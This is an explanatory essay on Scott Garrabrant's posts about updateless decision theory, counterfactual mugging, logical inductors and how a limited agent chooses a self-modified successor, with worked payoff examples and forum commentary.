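# Scott Garrabrant on kinds of updatelessness and on successor agents

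## How to tell whether an agent would want to rewrite itself

In decision theory, an agent is *updateless* if, whatever it learns, it follows the policy that was best according to its *prior*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the prior is the set of probabilities the agent held before it learned the new information. An *updateful* agent, the more familiar kind, revises its beliefs as it learns and takes whichever action looks best by the revised beliefs. The two usually behave alike, but they differ when somebody else acts on a prediction of what the agent would do. In those cases, an updateful agent can often foresee that it will later make a choice it now considers a mistake, and it would edit its own source code to prevent this if it could.

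Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote four short forum posts in 2016 and 2017 on what happens to this idea when the agent learns things by calculating as well as by looking:

- *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors*, 3 November 2016, about a proposed updateless agent that turns out to know the digits of pi it should be ignoring.
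- *Updatelessness and Son of X*, 4 November 2016, about the agent that a given agent would turn itself into.
- *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, 17 April 2017, about agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs.
- *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, 27 October 2017, about a limited agent that hands control to a more powerful one.

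LessWrong (2016), the forum where much of this literature appeared, lists the first two posts under Garrabrant's name on consecutive days. It and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, now hold the archive of the smaller agent-foundations forum. The posts address part of the wider problem of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it acts on, and so also has to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey this problem in *Embedded Agency*.

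### Newcomb's problem

The two dominant theories in the academic debate are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). An EDT agent ranks acts by the outcomes it expects given that it does them, while a CDT agent ranks them by the outcomes they would cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how to make the causal question precise by drawing a graph of what causes what, cutting the arrows that lead into the agent's action, setting the action to a chosen value, and seeing what changes downstream.

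The standard case that divides them is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

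The EDT agent takes one box, because it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that it takes one, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 given that it takes both. The CDT agent takes both, because nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box, and two boxes hold $1,000 more than one whatever the opaque box contains. The predictor foresees this reasoning, so the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000.

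If the CDT agent were offered, the day before the prediction, a way to bind itself to take one box, it would eagerly accept, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory*. Binding itself before the prediction would *cause* the predictor to fill the box, and CDT counts effects of this kind. They contrast this with a case in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. There the CDT agent would turn down a binding promise not to smoke, since the promise would not affect the lesion. The agent wants to bind itself in Newcomb's problem because the predictor works from a model of the agent, and changing the agent would change the model.

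So far EDT seems to give an agent no reason to rewrite itself, but only because the agent cannot see into the second box. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if she predicts that the agent will take it alone on finding it full. An EDT agent that can already see the million gets no further good news from leaving the $1,000, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives their expected winnings as $11,000, against $990,010 for an agent that has bound itself to take one box if the second is full. (The extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs, the box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000.) Either agent would accept the binding if somebody offered it in time, which for the EDT agent means before it sees what is in the boxes.

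### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed a coin-toss problem that isolates the effect of making an observation. He posted it on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The figures here are from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads, and pays it $100 if so.

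Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying loses $10 and refusing loses nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. The $100 was available only if the coin landed tails. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, used larger stakes ($100 against $10,000, so that paying is worth $4,950 in advance) and granted that handing over the money seems absurd after the coin has landed.

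The story can feel like a trick, and Garrabrant prefers a card game described in LessWrong's entry on the problem. Player A draws a card, high or low, and may show it. Player B, who predicts A's behaviour almost perfectly, then states an honest probability *p* that the card is high, and A loses *p*² dollars. If A never shows the card, B always answers one half and A loses 25 cents a round. If A shows low cards, A loses nothing on those, but B infers that any hidden card is high, so A loses a dollar on each high card, an average of 50 cents a round. So before the deal A wants to keep every card hidden, but after drawing a low card, A wants to show it. A is only trying to keep a secret, and anyone who bluffs or declines to comment has the same difficulty.

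### The test

These cases suggest a procedure for any agent and any decision:

1. Pick a moment before the information arrives and find the policy that the agent, by its beliefs and its way of deciding at that moment, would rate highest.
2. Work out what the agent will in fact do once it has the information.
3. Compare the two. If the agent rates the policy strictly above its own future conduct, it would rewrite itself given the chance, and would pay up to the difference to do so.

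In counterfactual mugging the difference is $45. The comparison follows LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, which calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, when offered an early commitment, it sometimes strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make at the time. This inconsistency can arise without a predictor, as when a person sets an early alarm in the evening and presses snooze in the morning.

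Whether an agent would want to rewrite itself can depend on the moment chosen in step 1. Suppose that Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent asked before the scan commits to paying, because its commitment will affect the simulation. If it is asked after the scan but before it learns how the coin landed, it declines, because committing can no longer change the scan. An EDT agent commits at any time before it learns the result, on the usual assumption that it treats its choice as strong evidence about the simulation.

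The test also detects agents that would pay blackmail. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a stock-trading agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, and demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. On receiving the demand, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal (a loss of $100 million) and refusing means there is one (a loss of $150 million), so it pays. If we run step 1 on the day before, a policy of paying loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million on average. A policy of refusing loses only the expected cost of the scandal, which is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. The EDT agent would therefore pay a large sum that day to rewrite itself so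 that it refuses.

A positive result does not always count against the agent's way of deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Almost any agent would rewrite itself to collect that prize, but we learn nothing from this about how to decide well. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the problem is *fair*, meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks or which programming language it runs in. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take.

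### Reflective stability, Son of X and UDT

An agent is *reflectively stable* if it does not want to replace its way of deciding with another. The test looks for an agent that knows it will take one action but would like to commit to a different one before learning a certain fact. Garrabrant says such an agent is not reflectively stable.

*Son of X* is the agent that an agent using decision theory X would turn itself into if it could. Son of CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if the prediction is made after the agent rewrites itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that stops using CDT at some time *t* still does badly in problems that began before *t*, because at *t* it saw nothing to gain from changing how it handles them. Garrabrant also argues that Son of X and updatelessness are nearly the same for an agent with limited computing power, but an example with an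 ordinary coin isn't enough to explain that argument.

The best-known attempt to design an agent with no reason to build a successor is updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009). Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. The algorithm returns the output that leads to the best result for the program as a whole. In counterfactual mugging, the program calls the algorithm once when Omega asks for the money and again, through Omega's prediction, when the coin lands the other way. The same output applies in both cases, and the best output is to pay.

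The formula for UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, differs only slightly from EDT's. Having observed *o*, an EDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *a*, *o*), its expected utility given the act and the observation. UDT 1.0 uses the prior and conditions only on the agent's responding to *o* with *a*, not on *o* having happened. The agent can still use evidence. Dai gives the example of an agent that has to state the probability that the next ball from an urn is red. The policy with the best expected score in advance is to count the balls already drawn and answer accordingly, as ordinary updating would recommend. Martín Soto makes the general point in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*: an updateless agent lets its actions depend on later information whenever its prior favours doing so.

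UDT 1.0 can still fail the test. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first choice is wiped before the second, but it knows which try it is on. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability *q* to choosing green on the other try, green has an expected value of $10*q* and red $5(1 − *q*), so it presses red when *q* is below 1/3. It can therefore press red both times and get only $5, and an agent that foresaw this would want to change itself. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010 as a fix, chooses the whole policy at once and so presses green both times.

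UDT 1.1 passes this test. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof and sketched one. For any policy that includes a step of self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without that step, by acting from the start as the modified agent would have acted. In a fair problem, the two policies do equally well. So no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification, and the agent, having already chosen the best policy, has no reason to rewrite itself.

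The proof is short because, in the model, a single calculation at the start settles the agent's response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues admit that no realistic agent could work this way, since it would have to do fresh thinking when it met a new situation. Garrabrant's posts are about this gap between the model and realistic agents.

### What the payer gets

The obvious complaint about counterfactual mugging is that the agent who pays Omega after heads gets nothing for it. That agent ends up $10 poorer in the actual world, whereas an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem ends up rich. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, another LessWrong post, the gain goes to "other possible selves" that the payer no longer believes exist.

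When a reader asked why it was good to be mugged in this way, Garrabrant answered that any agent who would refuse would have modified itself, before seeing the coin, into one that pays. So a capable agent that can edit itself and has thought about such games in advance will not stay disposed to refuse for long. It need not foresee Omega in particular, because a general resolution to act as it would have wished to commit itself would cover the case.

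I think this reply is right about which agents we should expect to meet, but weaker as a reason to hand over the money. Nesov's agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed. If it never made the general resolution, no earlier edit binds it, and the fact that it would have made one is not obviously a reason to lose $10 now. A symmetrical variant in LessWrong's entry somewhat supports the updateless side. In that version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An updateless agent gains $9,900 on either result and an updateful one gets nothing, so the agent that actually exists loses by updating. This doesn't show that paying is right in the original game, where the agent that pays ends up worse off.

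Academic philosophers tend to press the complaint further. The standard defence of taking both boxes is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that being worse off does not show that one chose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this defence to James Joyce. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, argues similarly in *On Functional Decision Theory* that agents of a certain kind may fare better without choosing rationally in the case at hand. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse, but the disagreement is narrower than it seems. The three-step test relies on the claim that an agent able to commit itself before the toss should do so. According to LessWrong's entry, people generally accept this claim and disagree only about what the agent should do if it hasn't committed.

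## What an agent can decline to update on: observations, axioms and computations

Omega could run the same game with the 87,653rd digit of pi instead of a coin. It would ask for $10 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, it would pay $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. To an agent that has not worked out the digit, this looks like counterfactual mugging with a coin, and a policy of paying is again worth $45. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, paying only loses $10. So the agent would want to rewrite itself before doing the calculation, even though the calculation involves no new observation of the world.

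An agent that is going to be updateless therefore has to settle what it will be updateless about. There are three candidates:

| What the agent might not update on | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| An observation | How a coin landed | No amount of thinking would settle it. The agent has to look. |
| Which logical theory holds | Whether the parallel postulate is one of the axioms | Both answers are consistent with everything the agent has accepted so far. Somebody has to specify the axioms. |
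| The result of a computation | A distant digit of pi | The answer already follows from what the agent knows. With enough time, it could find the answer in a sealed room. |

The middle row, on axioms, is the least familiar. Suppose a program receives a stream of true statements about points and lines without being told which geometry they describe. Euclid's first four postulates do not settle the fifth, about parallel lines, which holds on a flat surface and fails on some curved ones. The program can work out what follows in each geometry, but it could think for ever without learning which one the statements describe.

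Many real cases mix uncertainty about observations with uncertainty about computations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Somebody who knows the program might be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss sets the input, or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and they haven't had time to work that out themselves. We can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by asking what would still be unknown after unlimited thought.

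Garrabrant uses *logical updatelessness* only for computations, and came to that usage after trying to build an updateless agent out of uncertainty about axioms.

### Logical uncertainty and logical inductors

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can perform every relevant computation, which people can't. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of being offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts that almost everybody is sure of, but few people would be confident of it in time.

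Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about the result of a computation. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A logical inductor avoids this by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run efficiently. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal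 Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that, roughly, a trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders can exploit.

Suppose an inductor prices shares in the statements "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" for larger and larger *n*, and no trader can calculate the digits in time. If the inductor kept pricing these shares at 6 cents, a trader could keep buying them. About one in ten would pay $1, for an average profit of 4 cents a share. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, which is the sensible probability for somebody who hasn't done the calculation. When the theorem prover reaches a particular digit, the price of that share moves to $1 or $0.

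Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful bound on how soon the prices become good.

### The universal inductor attempt

An updateless agent needs a prior to go back to. Garrabrant's first candidate was a *universal inductor*, which is roughly a logical inductor without a theorem prover. It assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits without being told what the bits stand for. If the bits stand for statements of arithmetic and we condition on the axioms, the probabilities behave like those of an ordinary logical inductor for arithmetic. Before conditioning, they look like the beliefs of an agent that has not yet learned any mathematics.

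In the failed attempt of November 2016, Garrabrant's agent has two parts. The first proves a list of logical facts. The second, without seeing that list, considers every policy and picks the one with the highest expected utility according to the universal inductor. A policy here is a rule that assigns one of two actions to each possible list. The agent then takes the action that the chosen policy assigns to the list it proved.

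The agent still doesn't pay when Omega uses a digit of pi, even though it chooses its policy before the digit appears on any list, because the digit is already in the prior. A universal inductor gives more weight to strings that a short program can produce, and a short program can print the digits of pi forever. A program that follows pi up to some distant place and then departs from it also has to specify that place, which takes about 20 more bits for a typical place among the first million. Each extra bit roughly halves the weight, so the departing string gets about a millionth of the weight given to the true digits of pi.

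We can also see this without counting bits. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a LessWrong post from May 2018, relies on the complete expansion of pi having positive probability. Suppose this probability is 0.00100, and all strings that agree with pi for the first *n* digits have a total probability of 0.00101. Then an inductor that has seen *n* digits assigns probability 0.00100/0.00101, or about 99%, to all later digits matching pi too. As *n* grows, the total shrinks towards 0.00100, and the inductor becomes almost certain of digits it has not seen.

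Garrabrant concluded that universal induction models uncertainty about which theory one is in, and is the wrong model for uncertainty about a computation's output. On this view, being updateless about axioms is mostly a distraction, and so was much of the early work on assigning probabilities to complete theories.

A commenter replied that nobody had studied complete theories for their own sake. Researchers had hoped that asking what a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop) would output would be a useful analogy for asking what a long computation will output. The commenter thought the analogy had been useful but that it was time to move on. This is a fair account of the history, but the analogy fails in the respect that matters for updatelessness. An agent without a halting oracle really is ignorant of some of its answers, because no computation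 can replace it. A digit of pi, however, follows from what the agent already has, and any prior good enough to be useful tends to contain it.

### What the predictor would have to imagine

*Doubts about Updatelessness* considers what a universal inductor would do if Omega used a distant binary digit of pi. Omega pays $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. For an agent with no idea of the digit, a policy of paying is worth 50 cents. But a universal inductor that has run for long enough is almost sure of the digit. If it is 1, the policy is worth nearly $2, because the agent expects never to have to pay. If it is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses. The agent therefore seems to collect the $2 if the digit is 1 and keep its dollar if it is 0.

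Whether the agent collects the reward depends on how Omega works out what the agent would have done. Suppose the digit is 1. Omega has to imagine the agent in a world where it is 0, but no such world is consistent. Omega could tamper with the agent's calculation of pi, but the inductor's traders calculate pi in countless ways, some of them heavily disguised. Suppose the tampering misses the main traders in one inductor but affects those in another. In Omega's simulation, the first inductor still believes that the digit is 1, so it pays and gets the reward. The second comes to believe that the digit is 0, so it refuses and gets nothing. The two have the same beliefs and do the same things in the real world, so the payoff depends on how the agent thinks, which makes the problem unfair in the sense that Demski and colleagues use.

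This argument is about an inductor powerful enough to know the digit already. A weaker agent that expects to calculate the digit next week still has a reason to commit itself today. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* modelled such an agent as a program that looks for short proofs. The predictor uses medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof can settle the digit. The agent finds a short proof that paying gives −$100 on one answer and $10,000 on the other, a total of $9,900, so it pays. However, it can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate, so it can't rule out that a medium-length proof settles the digit, in which case the predictor could end up rewarding everybody. Someone replied that a logical inductor might learn from experience which digits are hard, and the commenter accepted that this could be right.

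*Doubts about Updatelessness* also contains a more practical result, about which facts an agent has any reason to ignore. Suppose that Omega's game depends on a random bit, with the same $2 and $1 stakes, and that the agent can first look at a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time:

- If it ignores the clue and always pays, it makes 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average.
- If it pays only when the clue is 1, it makes 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 in those cases and nothing in the rest, or $0.625 on average.

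So the agent should look at the clue if Omega keeps the clue the same when it imagines the bit coming out differently. If Omega would change the clue too, the agent does better by choosing its policy before looking. An updateless agent therefore needs to ignore only what the predictor varies.

### The hidden-bit problem

In April 2017, Garrabrant posed a problem in which the predictor varies a single random bit and knows exactly what the agent would do in either case. The problem doesn't require imagining impossible mathematics, but logical inductors still fail it.

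The agent *A* outputs either 5 or 10. It knows a fair random bit *b*, and the predictor *Q*, which is much more powerful in other respects, does not. The agent's utility is

*U* = (*A* + 100 × *b* × *Q*(*A* = 5 given *b* = 0)) / 1000.

The agent always gets its own number, in thousandths. If *b* = 1, it also gets up to 0.1 more, depending on how confident the predictor is that it would have taken 5 if *b* had been 0. With an accurate predictor, the four possible policies give:

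| Policy | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 10 only if *b* = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 only if *b* = 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that knows *b* always chooses 10. If *b* = 0, the prediction is multiplied by zero, so choosing 10 yields 0.005 more than choosing 5. If *b* = 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if *b* were 0. It can't change that now, so choosing 10 again yields 0.005 more. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets 0.010 instead of 0.0575. Before learning *b*, it would give up as much as 0.0475 to be a different agent.

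Garrabrant made the predictor powerful to prevent another problem. An agent that learns from experience has to try each action at random now and then, or it will have no data on the actions it avoids. Suppose there is no hidden bit, and the agent's own inductor makes the prediction. The inductor can't predict the random trials, so its prediction is the same whether the trial is 5 or 10. The agent learns that 10 is always slightly better and misses the large reward. A strong predictor can predict the trials too, so trying 5 yields 0.105, and the agent would learn to take 5 if *b* were not hidden.

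Garrabrant thinks this problem comes up all the time, though it looks contrived. Somebody with no secret may still decline to answer questions, even though refusing hurts them somewhat socially, so that their silence will give nothing away when they do have one. Similarly, in poker, you win more with a strong hand (*b* = 1) if the other players think you would also have bet on a weak one (*b* = 0), and to make them think so you have to lose some money by bluffing.

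A Bayesian agent could solve the problem with updateless decision theory. Its current beliefs are its prior conditioned on its observations, so it can set aside the observation of *b*, return to assigning each value a probability of one half, and pick the best row of the table.

A logical inductor's beliefs don't have this structure. Today's prices result from a long history of trading, and we can't recover them by conditioning the first day's prices on what has happened since. Early prices may not even be consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that on day 17 assigns 0.12 to "*X* and *Y*" but only 0.01 to *Y*. The usual rule for conditional probability divides the first number by the second, which would give *X* a probability of 1,200% given *Y*. They also proved that we can change the prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on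 day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. So nothing guarantees that the beliefs of any particular early day are sensible enough to use for choosing a policy.

Waiting longer improves an inductor's prices, but it also removes the ignorance that an agent needs when it has to ignore a computation. In the limit, an inductor gives probability 0 to every statement that can be disproved, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that it would give reasonable answers about what else would be true if such a statement were. Universal inductors were meant to supply the missing prior, since they are proper probability distributions at every stage, but they already contain the digits of pi.

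### Who gains from not updating

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018), which appears to be by Abram Demski rather than Garrabrant, divides the cases differently, by who gains when the agent declines to update. In *all-upside* cases, the agent that makes the choice is better off. In *mixed-upside* cases such as counterfactual mugging, the agent may lose so that its other possible selves can gain.

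The post's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box before it chooses. If it uses the result, it takes both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation but can foresee that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that declines to use the simulation, and predictably takes one box, gets $1,000,000. The case is all upside because there is no coin toss, so no unlucky version of the agent has to pay for a lucky one to gain.

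This division is independent of the one between observations and computations. Agent Simulates Predictor and the game with a digit of pi both depend on a computation, but only the first is all-upside. Problems that depend on observing a coin flip can also be of either kind. Ordinary counterfactual mugging is mixed, but the symmetrical variant, where Omega asks for money on both results, is all-upside.

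One commenter thought that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. In their view, the cases differ because the agent's choice in Agent Simulates Predictor can rule out the situation it seems to be in, whereas the agent that Omega asks for $10 exists whatever it decides. The reply distinguished instead between all-upside commitments, which are certain to be improvements, and mixed-upside commitments, which are gambles. The prior matters much more in mixed cases because it sets the odds.

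It is hard to assign odds to mathematical statements. Suppose Omega says that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to somebody who would hand over $1 given that it is 3. Paying seems absurd. One suggestion in the comments was that the agent should consider how Omega chose the statement. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods, the agent should refuse, even if it could not have told in advance that they were false. If Omega uses a fair process that is just as likely to pick a truth, paying could be part of a policy that does well on average, even when the statement turns out to be silly.

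It may be possible to handle the two kinds separately. According to the post, asymptotic decision theory gets the all-upside cases right but not the mixed ones. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* presents the theory as a proposal for agents that use logical inductors and leaves some basic questions about its performance open. Choosing a policy with an inductor that has run only briefly gets both kinds right to a limited extent.

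Another commenter saw no point in studying theories that leave out the mixed cases, since an agent that can edit itself would soon abandon such a theory. The reply was that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical induction. If so, either an agent would have to become reflectively stable without being fully updateless in mixed cases, or we would have to give up on reflective stability and find another way to get what we wanted from it.

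## How a limited agent chooses its successor

The day after Garrabrant wrote up the failure of universal inductors, he proposed getting the ignorance that an updateless agent needs from a shortage of computing power instead. An agent that has had very little time to calculate really doesn't know the 87,653rd digit, so it can choose the policy. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent is itself a computation, so it can't ignore the results of every computation. It can ignore all but a small class of them. Garrabrant therefore gives the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed budget, and lets it use whatever it can work out within that budget.
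2. The agent will learn the results of harder computations later. The limited part chooses in advance how to respond to them, by assigning an action to each way they might turn out.
3. This policy is equivalent to a single program. People usually write a policy as a table of inputs and outputs, but here the inputs are results of computations, so one program can do the calculations and then look up the action. Conversely, any program can serve as a policy. We treat the program's own output as the result to be learned, and the table simply tells the agent to do whatever the output is.
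4. So the limited agent is choosing a program to run when it has more computing power, which is also what an agent does when it rewrites itself. The later agent is the updateless version of the first, because it follows a policy that the first chose before learning the harder results. It is also the first agent's son.

The argument assumes that the agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. Without that growth, the policy has no harder results to respond to. An agent that can't rewrite itself keeps deciding in its usual way after it learns the digit, so it refuses to pay Omega.

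Garrabrant leaves open how the limited agent ranks the programs it could become. It might use CDT, EDT or something else. He notes that standard UDT has the same gap, which people often fill with EDT. Each decision theory X therefore has its own logically updateless version, which Garrabrant claims is the same as Son of X. Wei Dai commented that this seemed the obvious next step for UDT, and that he had proposed something similar, called UDT2, on a mailing list in 2011.

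### A bet and a mugging

Suppose an agent can't yet calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi but will have enough computing power next week. It expects two offers then. A bookmaker will ask whether the digit is even or odd, paying $10 for a right answer and taking $10 for a wrong one. Omega will also play its game with the digit, asking for $10 if it is even and offering the $100 reward if it is odd. The agent gives each parity a probability of one half, and compares three programs:

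| Program | Bet | Omega's game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the parity and pay Omega | $0 | $45 | $45 |
| Calculate the digit and use it for both decisions | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Calculate the digit, use it for the bet, and pay Omega regardless | $10 | $45 | $55 |

The agent chooses the third program. If the digit is even, the program wins $10 from the bookmaker and then pays Omega $10, although it knows by then that paying gains it nothing. If the digit is odd, it collects $110.

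So the successor can know the digit, using it for one decision and ignoring it for the other. This also makes Omega's task easier, because the part of the program that responds to Omega never reads the digit. Omega can therefore tell what the program would do if the digit were even without imagining different arithmetic.

If the first agent could have worked out before choosing that the digit was even, it would have written a program that refuses to pay.

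### What the successor inherits

The parent agent's decision theory matters because a successor keeps some of its parent's mistakes. Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon and will play Newcomb's problem that evening. It doesn't know whether the predictor scans it before or after noon, so it writes a rule for each case.

If the scan is at 1 pm, the new program will affect the prediction, so the agent writes a rule to take one box. If the scan was at 11 am, nothing the agent does at noon can affect the prediction, so it writes a rule to take both boxes, expecting to gain $1,000.

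The second rule loses the agent money. A predictor who scanned the agent at 11 am can work out that it will rewrite itself at noon, and what the new program will do, so she leaves the opaque box empty. Even if the agent foresees this, it keeps the exception for early scans, because a CDT agent counts only what its rewriting would cause, and by that calculation dropping the exception would lose $1,000.

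According to *Son of CDT*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, the same cut-off applies to all the successor's descendants, so a program that the son writes at 3 pm will still treat noon as the dividing line. The son's choice depends on whether the rewriting causally affected the predictor's knowledge. If she makes her prediction at 1 pm from a copy of the code that she took at 11 am, the son takes both boxes.

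Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. A researcher who has a copy of an agent's original code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

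The agent would do best to rewrite itself to refuse to pay, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and leave it alone. A CDT agent instead reasons that rewriting itself can't change what the researcher predicts from the old code. If the researcher predicts that it will refuse, it is safe either way. If the researcher predicts that it will pay, the virus is coming, and paying loses $100 million while refusing loses $150 million. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein add that if it were sure the researcher would predict payment, it would give up $49 million to stop somebody else from rewriting it to refuse.

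### Whether to trust the choice

Garrabrant finds agents like Son of CDT unsatisfying to think about because they are opaque and unmotivated. To study Son of X, one has to work out what X would turn into, and one probably understands the result much less well than X. The philosophical arguments for CDT give no reason to treat noon as special, and anyone with a good reason to like Son of CDT would probably have given it its own name. If Garrabrant's equivalence is right, both complaints also apply to logical updatelessness.

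One commenter, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, agreed that this makes Son of X unsatisfying to think about, but didn't see why it was a problem for building X. The commenter argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't, we are in trouble whatever it turns into. They accepted that a poor decision theory would do some harm, but thought other AI alignment problems were much more urgent.

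The noon example partly supports this reply. Anyone who objects to the son taking both boxes after an 11 am scan should object to CDT for the same reason, so the son hasn't introduced a new mistake. But we might trust X with everyday choices, whose results it can learn from, and still doubt a single early choice that binds it from then on, because a limited agent makes that choice when it knows least.

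Another commenter, apparently Vladimir Nesov, treated the problem as one of values. An updateful agent that sees heads stops caring about what would have happened after tails. It can preserve that concern by rewriting itself before the toss. But rewriting preserves only the values the agent has at the time, so an agent that has already seen heads will build a successor that doesn't care about tails either. The commenter thought it was even less clear how rewriting would help with uncertainty about computations, and concluded that the values have to be formulated differently from the start.

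The same commenter suggested giving all versions of an agent one fixed definition of values, while letting them make decisions in different ways and cooperate as unrelated agents would. UDT instead relies on the versions reasoning alike, which is harder to arrange when some have more computing power than others. Dai asked how anyone knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so widely, since it seemed to him only possible. The commenter admitted being "utterly confused" about how to define such values.

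This objection means that an agent can choose its successor correctly by its own standards and still get a bad one. It doesn't refute the equivalence, which is supposed to hold for bad decision theories as well as good ones.

### Handing control to a stronger agent

In the bookmaker example, the first agent understands everything about its successor except one digit. Most successors would be harder to assess. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant argues that this difficulty is why logical updatelessness is hard while empirical updatelessness is easy.

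In the usual models of empirical updatelessness, the agent is logically omniscient, so it starts out as powerful as it will ever be. Suppose it will see 20 coin tosses. It can work out the best action for each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences and list them in a table. Its later versions only have to look up the right row. Garrabrant suggests that we can view such a model as containing only one agent, the one at the beginning.

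An agent that will learn by calculating can't prepare in this way. Its later versions will know more mathematics and be better at reasoning. The first version isn't powerful enough to hold a response to everything they might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program instead. Similarly, someone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do may have good reasons to expect strong moves, but they can't list them in advance.

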